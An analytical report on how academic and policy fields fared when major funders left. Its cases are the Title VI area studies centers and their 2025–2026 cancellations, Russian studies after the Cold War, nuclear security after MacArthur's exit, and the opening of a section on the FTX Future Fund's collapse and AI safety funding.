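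Enrollment in the less common languages doubled during the worst years for federal and foundation money. Hebrew accounts for over a third of the 1974 total, and Title VI probably had little to do with its popularity, but enrollment nearly doubled even excluding Hebrew. Universities had hired the teachers during the 1960s, and students could keep taking their classes after the grants for new work shrank.

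Enrollments are a poor measure of the supply of experts, though. In 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, only 19 students in American colleges were learning Vietnamese. From 1959 to 1976, students with substantial training at the federally funded centers earned 8,620 doctorates, of which 231 were in Southeast Asian studies. In 1975, as Angola was entering a civil war, Congress could find only two academics able to give credible testimony on the country.

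### The warnings of the 1970s

Richard Lambert directed the most thorough study of the field in these years, a three-year review published in 1973. His demanding definition of a competent specialist included at least three years of residence in the region, ease in one of its languages, and current work on the area. Universities, foundations and the government had spent heavily for two decades because such people were scarce, yet Lambert found that hardly anyone had tried to count them. He proposed regular surveys to track their number and skills. By 1978 the government had funded only a pilot inventory of specialists on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

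Without a count, supporters of the program had trouble proving a shortage. They cited a 1975 estimate that for at least half of 13 widely spoken languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, fewer than 50 Americans had expert training. GAO was not convinced, because nobody had established how many experts would be enough. It still recommended continuing the program at a stable level, because it believed the universities and officials had built a system that could train specialists quickly in the next emergency and would be slow and costly to rebuild.

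Carter's commission on foreign languages and international studies reported in 1979 and called for $178 million in new funding, about twelve times the Title VI budget for 1978. The report arrived too late for that year's congressional hearings on the program, which reduced its influence. Congress still gave Title VI a permanent place in the Higher Education Act in 1980 and added grants to connect language study with business.

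The money came much more slowly. Title VI and its smaller companion program for study overseas received $18 million in 1978 and, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *International Education and Foreign Language Studies Program* (2001), $40 million in 1990. After inflation, that was a rise of only about a tenth. Lambert's 1986 complaint that federal support was still at the pilot stage was therefore fair. Title VI did not regain its 1967 value until 2002, when Congress raised its funding by 27% after the September 11 attacks. The National Research Council found that even in 2003 the three original programs had a quarter less than in 1967.

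George Kennan, the retired diplomat who had shaped American policy toward the Soviet Union, thought this dependence on emergencies was harmful. He told The New York Times that universities needed a long-term commitment because nobody could know which experts the country would need. He also suggested that Sputnik might have done more harm than good.

### IREX and the question of independence

IREX, which ran the academic exchanges with the Soviet Union, had better prospects of replacing Ford's money. Byrnes expected the State Department to make up much of it. By the formula, that would be a success, with *r* well above zero, but Byrnes feared that the government money would threaten IREX's independence.

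Title VI centers seemed much safer from federal interference than IREX, which relied on one government department to pay for most of its work. The original law barred officials from controlling what universities taught or whom they employed, and GAO added that the federal share of any one center's funding was too small to permit meaningful interference. But the government could still put pressure on a center by ending its grant.

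### The cancellation of 2025

By the end of the 1990s, foundations had substantially reduced their support for area studies, and the federal government had become the field's most important outside funder. If the government also withdrew, the field would have no other patron of similar size.

In spring 2025 the Department of Education closed the office that ran Title VI. Magdó reports that seven people had administered the program directly, and that their work passed to four others who already had full workloads. According to the language teachers' association ACTFL (2025), the department told grantees on September 10 that it would not renew their funding. The private colleges' association NAICU reported in *Funding for International Education Terminated* that the department moved the year's $86 million for international education to a one-time grant for historically Black colleges and universities.

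The department had this freedom because Congress had extended the previous year's funding without specific instructions for Title VI, instead of passing a detailed spending law for 2025. But under its own regulations, the department still needed evidence that a grantee had failed to meet the program's standards before it could refuse to continue a grant. Magdó notes that the letters contained none.

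The Council of National Resource Centers surveyed 124 grantees in the two largest programs, worth about $60 million together. Nine in ten replied, and 80 confirmed that they had asked the department to reconsider. Many cited reports they had already filed showing that they were meeting the program's goals. By September 30 the department had rejected the requests with identical letters. The centers had less than three weeks between the first notice and the final refusal, while Ford's grantees in the 1960s often had several years of committed money left.

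Thirteen centers for Russia, Eastern Europe and Eurasia, for example, lost more than $3.3 million in center grants, or about $250,000 each. Fourteen programs in the same field would also have awarded some 220 fellowships a year, worth around $4 million. Many centers combined leftover fellowship money from earlier years with emergency help from their universities, but this did not cover every student. Some graduate students enrolled elsewhere, and others had to decide whether to come to campus before they knew if they would be paid.

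Universities reacted differently. The University of Texas at Austin merged language departments, including Slavic and Eurasian Studies, and Indiana University had to consider which of its many languages to keep. Some centers received no operating budget for 2025–26, and several employees who ran fellowships or school programs received layoff notices for the spring. Other universities promised to keep their centers intact. The Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of large research universities, began pooling doctoral training in Central Asian studies so no campus had to offer everything.

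The protests against the University of North Carolina's plan to close the centers included more than 400 pages of letters from students, prison directors and institutions at home and abroad. Public programs of the kind Title VI paid for make up little of a university's teaching, but they had won the centers this support outside the faculty.

### A restoration that did not arrive

Congress restored the funding in January 2026, with support from both parties. It required the Department of Education to keep enough staff to run the program and to produce progress reports every two weeks with the State Department, its new partner in administering the grants. The departments had until September 30 to commit the money. In March they were more than seven months behind schedule.

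They then replaced the usual Title VI competition with a new one for Centers Aligned with Areas of National Need. NAICU's *Washington Update* reported that $70 million was available, with estimated awards of $1.2 million to $1.4 million for four-year projects. At that award size, the budget would fully fund 50 to 58 projects, compared with the 228 grants the department had cancelled. The U.S. Department of Education included Spanish and Portuguese among its examples of languages the new centers might teach. Universities had until July 7 to apply.

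On September 25, 2026, before the new program could begin, the White House asked Congress to cancel $69.6 million of the $70.3 million it had approved. Congress normally has 45 days to consider such a request, and the administration must spend the money if Congress does not agree. But the fiscal year ended five days after the request, so the money would lapse before Congress had to vote (Hermes, 2026, *Trump rescinds funds from higher ed programs*). Congress's audit office has in the past called this maneuver, known as a pocket rescission, illegal, and Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's spending committee, called this one unlawful. The administration says the law allows it.

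The centers had little reason to expect quick help from the courts. When the administration used the same tactic on foreign aid in 2025, a federal district court ruled against it, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling on procedural grounds and the money lapsed. The Joint National Committee for Languages, a lobbying group, warned in *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million* that universities that had applied for Title VI grants might receive nothing.

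The centers are in a weaker position than they were under Nixon. When his administration asked for no money in 1974, Congress appropriated $11.3 million and the program continued. In 2025 and 2026 Congress again provided money that the president had not wanted to spend, but the department redirected the 2025 funds and the White House moved to cancel the 2026 funds. The programs for study overseas escaped the 2026 cancellation. The centers began the 2026–27 academic year facing a second year without their federal grants, and some were asking foundations and private donors to help replace the money.

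## What happened to Russian studies when the Cold War ended?

Russian studies lost its main justification in 1991 but kept many of its university centers. Enrollment in Russian fell by almost half in about five years. Faculty losses were worst in the social sciences, where departments often replaced retiring Russia specialists with people who worked on other subjects. The field went on shrinking after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so a lower need for experts can't fully explain the decline.

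### What Soviet studies was for

In March 1946 the US government employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union. Two years later the new CIA had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian, as the historian David Engerman recounts in *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*. The government needed more people who knew the country, and the foundations that built area studies agreed to help train them.

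Engerman, who wrote *Know Your Enemy*, a history of Russian studies, told Inside Higher Ed that the field's founders had met in wartime intelligence and military training. They taught students Russian along with Russia's history, politics and economy. American scholars could rarely visit, so they had to learn to work from indirect evidence, such as translated and indexed Soviet newspapers. In 1950 Harvard began interviewing Soviet citizens who had stayed in Germany after the war. The Air Force paid for the project, and some officers hoped it would help them choose bombing targets. The scholars instead produced a study of Soviet society, which they found stable and fairly well supported by its citizens. Research on the Soviet economy for the RAND Corporation became the basis of the CIA's estimates.

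The founders also argued that Russia was a "world civilization" that deserved study whoever governed it. This argument was probably less persuasive to the Air Force, but it would still hold after the Cold War.

They did much less for the study of Ukrainians, Estonians and the other peoples of the Soviet Union. Michael Karpovich, a prominent Harvard historian, supervised eight dissertations on them, and only one was published. Many scholars assumed that national identities would matter less as the country modernized.

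### Decline before and after 1991

Engerman dates the start of the decline to well before the Soviet collapse. By the late 1960s, government agencies wanted research they could use at once, and younger scholars were more suspicious of working for them. Political scientists were also arguing over whether their departments needed regional experts or general theorists. Ford's withdrawal and the cuts to Title VI came in the same period, so the field had already been declining for twenty years when the Cold War ended.

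College enrollment in Russian fell quickly, from about 45,000 students in 1990 to about 25,000 in 1995, according to the Modern Language Association's counts. The National Foreign Language Center's *Russian in the United States* (1995) called for intervention to strengthen the country's overall capacity in the language. In the 1990s, the Social Science Research Council, which had done as much as anyone to establish area studies, shifted its focus from world regions to subjects that crossed borders.

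The loss of professors in those years is much harder to measure. When the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed the field in 2015, he found little or no concrete data on whether it had declined since 1991. Richard Lambert had complained in 1973 that hardly anyone counted the country's area specialists, and this was still largely true forty years later.

### New names and new methods

The field's organizations soon changed their names. Harvard's Russian Research Center became the Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies, and the National Council for Soviet and East European Research replaced "Soviet" with "Eurasian". In December 1993, Congress replaced "Soviet and Eastern European studies" in its main law on the subject with references to the independent states of the former Soviet Union, according to the text on Justia. The law still gave preference to the Russian language.

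Teaching changed less than the names did. At universities that answered surveys in both 2015 and 2022, master's degrees in the field fell from 294 in the first five-year period to 261 in the second. The number of degrees with a focus on Russia barely changed, from 181 to 182, so Russia's share rose from 62% to 70%.

The larger adaptation was in research. Russia specialists in political science increasingly used statistics and formal theory and compared Russia with other countries, because their departments rewarded this work. They gained readers outside the field and could publish in their discipline's main journals. But their students took fewer courses about Russia, and many scholars studied the country less as their careers went on. For example, a political scientist who used Russian elections to test a general theory could later test it on Brazil.

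### Title VIII

Title VIII is a small State Department program that pays for research and training on the countries of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The original plan would have made its funding more secure. In January 1983, Representative Lee Hamilton introduced a bill to put $50 million into a trust fund and spend only the interest. The bill, among the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *(Eastern Europe) EE Research & Training Act of 1983-USSR*, describes independent knowledge of the Soviet Union as "of the utmost importance for the national security of the United States".

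Budget officials objected that July. They wrote that the State Department had not shown a shortage of experts and seemed to have more qualified applicants than it needed for work on Eastern Europe. They also preferred annual appropriations, which the president and Congress could review. They got most of what they wanted when the law passed that November with no trust fund. The funding clause in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 4508* allowed up to $5 million for 1984 and set aside $5 million for 1985. The department asked for nothing in the first year and $5 million in the second.

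By 2012 Title VIII had about $3.3 million. The $5 million planned for 1985 would have been worth nearly $11 million by then, more than three times as much. The program received nothing for fiscal year 2013. In *The Decline of International Studies*, the political scientist Charles King compared the $3.3 million saved to the price of two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Carnegie Moscow Center listed the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and the Social Science Research Council among the organizations whose programs had relied on the money.

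The trust fund would have only partly protected the program. Government bonds paid around 10% in the mid-1980s, which would have given the fund about $5 million a year. In 2013 they paid around 2%, which would have given it about $1 million. That is little for a national research program, but it would have kept some fellowships going through the year when Congress provided none.

Scholars lobbied to restore Title VIII funding. CAA, the association of art historians and artists, circulated a letter to its members noting that the program had helped educate two secretaries of state, Madeleine Albright and Condoleezza Rice. The program returned with $1.5 million for fiscal year 2014, less than half of its 2012 budget. Park welcomed even this amount in *Title VIII Funding Returns* because it kept the program going, and scholars could then ask Congress for more. But the money did not reach the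 field until 2015, according to King, so the field was without it when Russia seized Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine.

### Too few posts

Gerber's *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (2015) counted professors and doctorates at 36 universities, including most or all of the leading ones. It counted only doctorates with at least a quarter of their content on Russia.

| Discipline | Faculty posts | Current doctoral students | Doctorates in about five years |
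|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages and literature | 161 | 218 | 127 |
| History | 69 | 115 | 66 |
| Political science | 50 | 57 | 35 |
| Anthropology | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Economics | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Sociology | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Geography | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Economics had one post for Russia specialists for every three universities and produced fewer than one new PhD in the field a year. Political science had traditionally employed more Russia specialists than any other social science, but even Berkeley and Harvard had fewer than before. Gerber called the situation in the social sciences a crisis, although he thought research on Russia was still strong in many respects.

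Judging by these numbers, the universities lacked posts more than graduates. If a professor keeps a post for about thirty years, 50 posts in political science produce fewer than two openings a year, and the same universities were awarding seven doctorates a year. In Slavic departments the figures are about five openings and 25 doctorates. Some graduates go to other colleges or into government, but only a quarter of the Slavists in Gerber's survey who had earned doctorates since 2010 held tenured or tenure-track posts. RealClearWorld's *The Slow Death of Russian, Eurasian Studies* (2014) had also blamed the decline on a lack of careers and money, as well as a lack of interest.

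The posts that remained were in ordinary departments, which had protected professors from the cuts of the 1970s. But when a professor left, the department chose the successor, and Russian studies could lose the post to someone who studied voting in general. Russian studies centers had very little influence over these decisions. Gerber advised private donors to help pay for new posts for Russia experts in social science departments.

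Gerber and Zaslavsky (2023), in *The State of Russian Studies in the United States*, repeated the survey in late 2022, but only 20 universities gave usable answers. Those that had answered both times reported fewer Russia specialists on their faculties, fewer current doctoral students and fewer doctorates. Because different universities replied, the totals can't be compared directly. The number of doctoral students for each faculty post is a somewhat safer measure:

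| Doctoral students per post | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages and literature | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| History | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Political science | 1.1 | 0.8 |

By this measure, history and political science were losing students faster than professors, so more of their decline may still be to come.

### Did the country need fewer experts?

There is a good case that Russian studies should have shrunk. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear rival with a planned economy and a closed society, and much of what specialists knew about it was no longer useful. Engerman himself thinks scholars should teach about the whole world instead of concentrating on today's enemies, which would give Russia a smaller share than it had in 1960. Universities were also training more Slavists than they would hire, so it is hard to argue that there was a shortage.

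The opposing argument is that a country can't predict which experts it will need and can't produce them quickly. King made a version of this argument in 2015, when he called it an odd time to cut support for the next generation of specialists.

How long rebuilding takes depends on how much effort a country makes. Training the first generation of American specialists took about a decade. According to Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Engerman, American scholars published more academic books on the Soviet Union in the 1950s than in the previous half century. But they had linguists trained during the Second World War, several rich foundations and a frightened government, and Engerman doubts that anyone could repeat those conditions. In normal times, a student who began Russian as a college freshman in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, would need four years for a first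 degree and perhaps six or seven more for a doctorate, and so would have finished after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The decline continued after 2014, even though relations with Russia fell to their worst level since the Cold War, which suggests that it did not simply follow need. Title VIII came back at half its former size, and Russia-related centers lost three of their Title VI center grants in the next competition. Compared with 2009–2014, fewer students interested in Russia entered doctoral programs in 2017–2022, and research trips to Russia became rarer and shorter. Gerber and Zaslavsky partly blame the pandemic and the Russian government, which was making research in the country harder.

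After the 2022 invasion, people outside universities wanted to hear from experts on Russia. Social scientists in the survey gave an average of about six media interviews on the war that year. Yet enrollment in Russian fell by about 7% between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2022, and six of eight exchange programs with Russian institutions ended within weeks of the invasion. In the survey, 89% of scholars thought the war's effect on research about Russia was "very negative". 44% had abandoned or suspended a project on Russia, while 33% had started a new one. The 44% figure may be unreliable, because the published table has identical results for a separate question about moving away from Russia as a subject.

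More money for the old field might not have prepared the United States much better for Russia's war in Ukraine. Most American experts on Russia failed to predict the invasion. The most obvious gap was in knowledge of Ukraine, and it dates from the field's best-funded years, when hardly anyone published on the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples. Enrollment in Ukrainian more than doubled in the fall of 2022, which suggests that students respond quickly to events when a course is available, though beginners are far from being experts. About a third of the Russia scholars had also started new research on Ukraine, which they could do sooner than newcomers because they already knew the region and often had useful languages.

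The field is divided over whether to move money from the study of Russia to the study of other countries in the region. Only 6% of the scholars opposed devoting more resources to those countries, while 54% supported it as long as Russia didn't lose money and 40% supported it even if Russia did.

I think the first claim is right about the size of the field in the 1990s but wrong about what happened later. Departments hired political scientists according to fashions in the discipline, which had little to do with how many Russia experts the government needed. "Destroyed" is too strong, since the field was still producing good research and new doctorates in 2022. But the cuts saved little money. Thirty years of Title VIII at its 2012 level would have cost about $100 million, and even a slightly better-informed policy toward Russia could be worth far more.

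### The field in 2025 and 2026

The university centers lost their Title VI grants in September 2025, and Magdó lists Russian and the languages of Ukraine among those at heightened risk. Title VIII proved more dependable. In February 2026, University of Michigan CREES's *Title VIII Funding is Now Available* (2026) relayed an announcement of scholarships for graduate students to study Russian and other regional languages abroad that summer and fall. The organizers expected to distribute their existing grants in full and noted that the scholarships had become especially useful to students who had lost other funding.

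Access to Russia got worse. In December 2025, Russian prosecutors labeled George Washington University an "undesirable" organization because of its Russia Program, according to *Russia labels GW as ‘undesirable’ organization, citing program’s claims about Ukraine war* (Iglesias, 2025). Russians who work with an organization labeled this way risk prosecution, so the label can end a collaboration that both scholars want to continue.

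The Kennan Institute came closest to closing. It had been the Wilson Center's oldest and largest regional program, part of the center for more than fifty years, and gave fellowships to scholars of Russia and its neighbors. Hamilton's bill had named the Wilson Center as one of three institutions already doing such work on a national scale. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for closing the center (Kramer 2025, *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center*). A team from the Department of Government Efficiency arrived about two weeks later. *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (Bravender 2025) describes the rapid dismantling that followed.

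The institute reopened as an independent think tank, with a public launch that November. Its director, the historian Michael Kimmage, had joined it while it still belonged to the Wilson Center. In 2026 it advertised six-month fellowships for ten scholars, journalists and other experts (UT Austin's *Kennan Institute Digital Fellowship 2026-2027*).

Private money helped the Kennan Institute through the change. Carnegie Corporation, which had supported the field since the 1940s and paid for both national surveys, gave the institute a grant in March 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Kennan Institute* (2026) describes it as "a final grant for core support", lasting 18 months. Core support can pay for salaries and rent, which project donors often won't cover. The grant will run out around September 2027, though Carnegie could still pay for individual projects after that. By October 2026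 the institute was asking the public for gifts, and Kennan Institute's *Donate* offered membership in three giving circles, at $250, $2,500 and $5,000.

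## What happened to nuclear security research when the MacArthur Foundation left?

Nuclear security research lost one of its largest private funders when the MacArthur Foundation made its last payments at the end of 2023. MacArthur had supplied about a third of the field's philanthropic money, and newer funders seem to have replaced only part of it. The foundation gave almost three years' notice and spent another $30 million before leaving, but most of the field's central institutes doubted they could continue working as before. This is the recent case closest to AI safety, because nuclear security is a small policy field made up largely of independent institutes that try to prevent a catastrophe and depend on a few donors.

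### A field already losing donors

MacArthur set up its nuclear program in 1984 to encourage research outside government. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports that it has since given roughly $550 million in nearly 2,000 grants. The money supported university researchers, activists and small institutes in Washington. Michael Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people like him could not have made a career in arms control without funders such as MacArthur and Carnegie Corporation.

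By 2021, MacArthur's grantees had few other large foundations to turn to, because funders had been leaving the field for decades. Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur vice-president, observed in 2001 that 75 foundations had made grants in international security in 1984 and only 25 in 1994. Persbo and Seyle (2025) add in *Reclaiming Relevance* that Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 2000s. The Hewlett Foundation started a nuclear program in 2008 and made the program's last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

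The best estimate of MacArthur's share comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), which uses the database of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations. It puts private funding for nuclear issues in 2014–2020 at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur Foundation records roughly agree, listing 228 grants worth $100.8 million over the same seven years, an average of $14.4 million a year.

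The $47 million leaves out government money. The 32% is an average, and some grantees depended on MacArthur much more heavily. Toma found that the foundation supported a number of organizations with few other major funders.

### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made its nuclear program one of its Big Bets, which were large, time-limited programs. The program focused on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. It aimed for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and for an international agreement on these materials by 2030.

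The foundation hired the evaluation firm ORS Impact to track the program's progress. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), based on evidence from May 2019 to June 2020, found that grantees had produced many credible policy proposals, supported talks between rival countries and contributed to small reductions in bomb materials. But the number of nuclear weapons had hardly changed since 2015, and the treaty system was considerably weaker, partly because of the first Trump administration's policies. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to the Big Bet's larger goals in the time available.

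At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to leave nuclear security, and it announced the decision in February 2021. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, gives the same reason as the evaluators in almost the same words.

That reason explains why MacArthur dropped the Big Bet, but not why it left the whole field. The evaluators had assessed one strategy, and they warned against applying their findings to nuclear security in general. They also suggested further work, including research on alternatives to deterrence, the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack. MacArthur used several of these suggestions to plan its final grants, though it could have used them to plan a new program.

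The foundation's policy of ending its programs probably mattered more than the evaluation. It scheduled all four Big Bets to close between 2023 and 2026, and MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* rules out reinstating any strategy that has ended. Julia Stasch, the president who launched them, had left in 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. Krepon points out that MacArthur's assets had grown significantly, so a lack of money wasn't the reason. The nuclear program did close earlier than MacArthur had originally planned, so the evaluation may have brought the exit forward. MacArthur's departure is therefore weak evidence that the field was no longer worth funding.

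### The notice and the final grants

MacArthur made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and its last payments at the end of 2023, and the projects ended in mid-2024 (Kalionzes and Schlater, *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*). Five months after the February 2021 announcement, John Tierney wrote urgently to supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, about losing MacArthur's support (Tierney, *‘A big blow’*, 2021). The center had worked with the foundation for more than two decades and was one of its larger grantees.

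MacArthur called its final spending a capstone. Most of the $30 million went to four purposes, which MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) itemizes:

| Purpose | Grantees | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping central institutes going | 10 | $12.8m |
| Bringing new people into the field | 13 | $5.5m |
| Research challenging deterrence theory | 5 | $4.3m |
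| Nuclear power, climate and security | 5 | $3.1m |

MacArthur's final round of funding, the capstone, averaged $10 million a year, a third less than its earlier giving. It worked partly like a tapering grant, since the central institutes received several years of general operating support, and some used it to look for other donors. One institute used its award to attract matching money from an individual donor, and another proposed to endow a permanent fellowship in nuclear policy.

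But half of the money in the table went to work that would soon need a new funder. The evaluators thought two years was too short for the deterrence scholars to produce much rigorous research. Efforts to bring in new people had a worse problem, since a few grantees reported that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

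MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan a program's end from the start and tell people about it clearly.

### What happened to the grantees

By the time the evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, nearly half of the ten central institutes had replaced some of the money they had lost, though possibly only a small fraction of it. Most of the ten worried about keeping up their usual work, a couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, one of the ten institutes, told Inside Philanthropy that the exit was disruptive.

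The evaluation's summary doesn't count layoffs, mergers or closures, and the individual cases are hard to attribute to MacArthur's departure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, closed its nuclear program and laid off its leading lawyer in the field. SEJ's *Environmental Groups Cut Programs as Funding Shifts to Climate Change* attributes this to donors' growing preference for climate work. Two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge in June 2022, when MacArthur was still making grants.

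Middlebury College is closing the degree programs at its Monterey institute, another of the ten, by 2027, including the degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. But the college's president blamed falling enrollment and operating deficits, according to WAMC's *Middlebury College announces elimination of graduate programs at its Monterey California campus* (2025). The institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies raises its own money and will continue. It is also expanding to Vermont, where a new office was due to launch officially in spring 2026, according to the center's *Center for Nonproliferation Studies Opens Vermont Office* (2025). University teaching protected area studies professors when grants ended, whereas at Monterey the research center is outlasting the teaching, though future specialists will have one fewer place to train.

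At least two other central grantees have attracted new money. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation gave $500,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate research institute, and $600,000 to Harvard for nuclear policy research. Grants of this size help large institutions that have other income, but they are little evidence of how smaller groups have fared when MacArthur was almost their only major funder.

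### Who replaced the money

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs grant funds, was the first large replacement funder. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation, and expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma calculated in 2022 that this would leave a gap of around $5 million a year once MacArthur's capstone ended. If Longview had given that amount and other funders had kept their giving the same, *r* would have been two thirds, and the field would have kept 89% of its former funding.

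Later figures are less encouraging. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation organized the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organization PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They promised up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). Carnegie was already funding the field, so some of its share might have gone there anyway.

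Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, contributes on a smaller scale. Its fund for global catastrophic risks made $1.68 million in grants in 2025, but much of that went to work on AI and biology. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists three grants mainly for nuclear work, totaling about $690,000. The largest was $400,000 for the Monterey center and the American Enterprise Institute to study how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun.

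| Source | Amount a year | Compared with MacArthur's $15m |
|---|---|---|
| Longview's plan in 2022 | about $10m | 67% |
| Consortium pledges from funders other than Carnegie | up to $3.1m | 21% |
| Founders Pledge's nuclear grants in 2025 | about $0.7m | 5% |

These amounts overlap, because Longview and Founders Pledge both give through the consortium, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

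The consortium's first grants totaled $5.44 million for 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists its own grants, including about $3.0 million for eight of those projects. The other funders therefore supplied about $2.5 million. Counting the shared grants once, Carnegie and the consortium announced $10.7 million that day.

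The new money also comes with more conditions than MacArthur's. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), the consortium offered up to $1 million for a project of up to three years, with no more than 15% for indirect costs such as rent and administration. It warned that it was unlikely to fund general capacity-building. An institute can start new research on these terms but would struggle to replace the operating support that kept its staff employed between projects.

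### Did the exit make each further dollar more valuable?

In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Benjamin Todd (2024), a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued that MacArthur's departure had created an unusually good opportunity for donors. Annual funding had fallen from $50 million to $30 million, less than a third of what the film *Oppenheimer* cost, and he wrote that people with decades of experience would no longer find jobs. Todd also thought a smaller donor could matter more in nuclear security than in AI safety, which was attracting more attention from donors.

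The argument relies on diminishing returns. If funders pay for the best projects first, a cut leaves some good projects without money, and the next donor can fund them. For example, if the benefit rises with the logarithm of total funding, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total. A fall from $47 million to $32 million would then make the next dollar 47% more valuable. With Todd's rounder figures, the increase is 67%.

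The result depends heavily on what the total includes. If governments spent another $1 billion a year on the same kind of work, the loss of $15 million would raise the value of the next dollar by only about 1.5%. Some government work, such as monitoring nuclear materials, probably overlaps with what foundations support. But governments have little reason to pay for independent criticism of nuclear policy, so Todd's case is stronger for that work.

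It also matters whether the lost projects were any good. SoGive, a group that assesses charities, replied to Todd that it had been excited about nuclear funding in 2020 for similar reasons. Some of the experts it then interviewed believed that MacArthur had left because the foundation saw too little impact for its money. Their claim goes further than ORS Impact's evaluation, which judged only the Big Bet. Still, Toma concedes that the effects of policy work are hard to measure, and a donor who can't tell which projects reduce the risk of war will have trouble finding the good ones MacArthur stopped funding.

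The opportunity also may not last. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". If experienced researchers had already found other careers, funders in 2024 would first have to pay to train new ones, and each dollar might achieve less than it would have before the exit.

Applications to the consortium give Todd's view some support. The consortium received nearly 500 in its first round and funded about one in forty. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, more than twelve times what the consortium awarded. Longview is raising money for this work, so it may be generous in what it calls promising, but even if only a quarter of that amount deserved support, the consortium left most of that quarter unfunded.

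### Did the return of nuclear danger bring money back?

In February 2022, four months before MacArthur decided on its last grants, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The foundation did not change its plans. Kalionzes and Schlater called 2022 a deeply challenging year for global peace but confirmed that all projects would end in 2024.

Other funders responded slowly. Carnegie launched the consortium more than three years after the invasion, saying that support for nuclear policy research had "dwindled in recent years" despite the growing danger. The next month, Persbo and Seyle called the situation a funding crisis. Their employer, PAX sapiens, helped fund the consortium, so they had an interest in attracting other funders, but their description fits the fact that the new grants were small.

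No one seems to have calculated a total for 2025 or 2026 in the same way as Toma's $47 million. Todd's $30 million is the most recent estimate, but it is close to the old total minus MacArthur's grants, so it may omit what Longview and others added. If Longview did reach $10 million a year, the total could be around $42 million. A range of $30 million to $42 million seems reasonable for the years since MacArthur left, and even $42 million is below the average before the war.

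New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, had joined the consortium in January 2026 and planned to help fund the second round of grants, with decisions due in late 2026. Meanwhile, the American government was losing experts. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* describes layoffs at the Department of Energy and a planned reorganization of the State Department's arms control work, and argues that researchers outside government therefore need new sources of support.

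## What did the collapse of the FTX Future Fund do to AI safety?

When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost a donor that had supplied around 30% of the field's philanthropic grants that year. Other funders probably replaced less than half of the money in 2023. Established research groups survived, though some had to repay grants. Individuals and new projects seem to have suffered most, because the Future Fund had supported many of them and the remaining funders became more selective. The largest of those funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also had reasons unrelated to FTX for raising its standards.

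### From launch to bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set out as a student to make as much money as possible and give it away. In late February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022), which he largely financed, announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute $1 billion. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its interests included AI, pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

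The Future Fund's staff wanted to test ways of giving away large sums quickly. They held an open call for three weeks, received over 1,700 applications and funded 69. They also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended grants, and the staff checked each one for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund approved one grant within a day so that a law student, who had to answer a law firm's job offer, could work on biosecurity instead.

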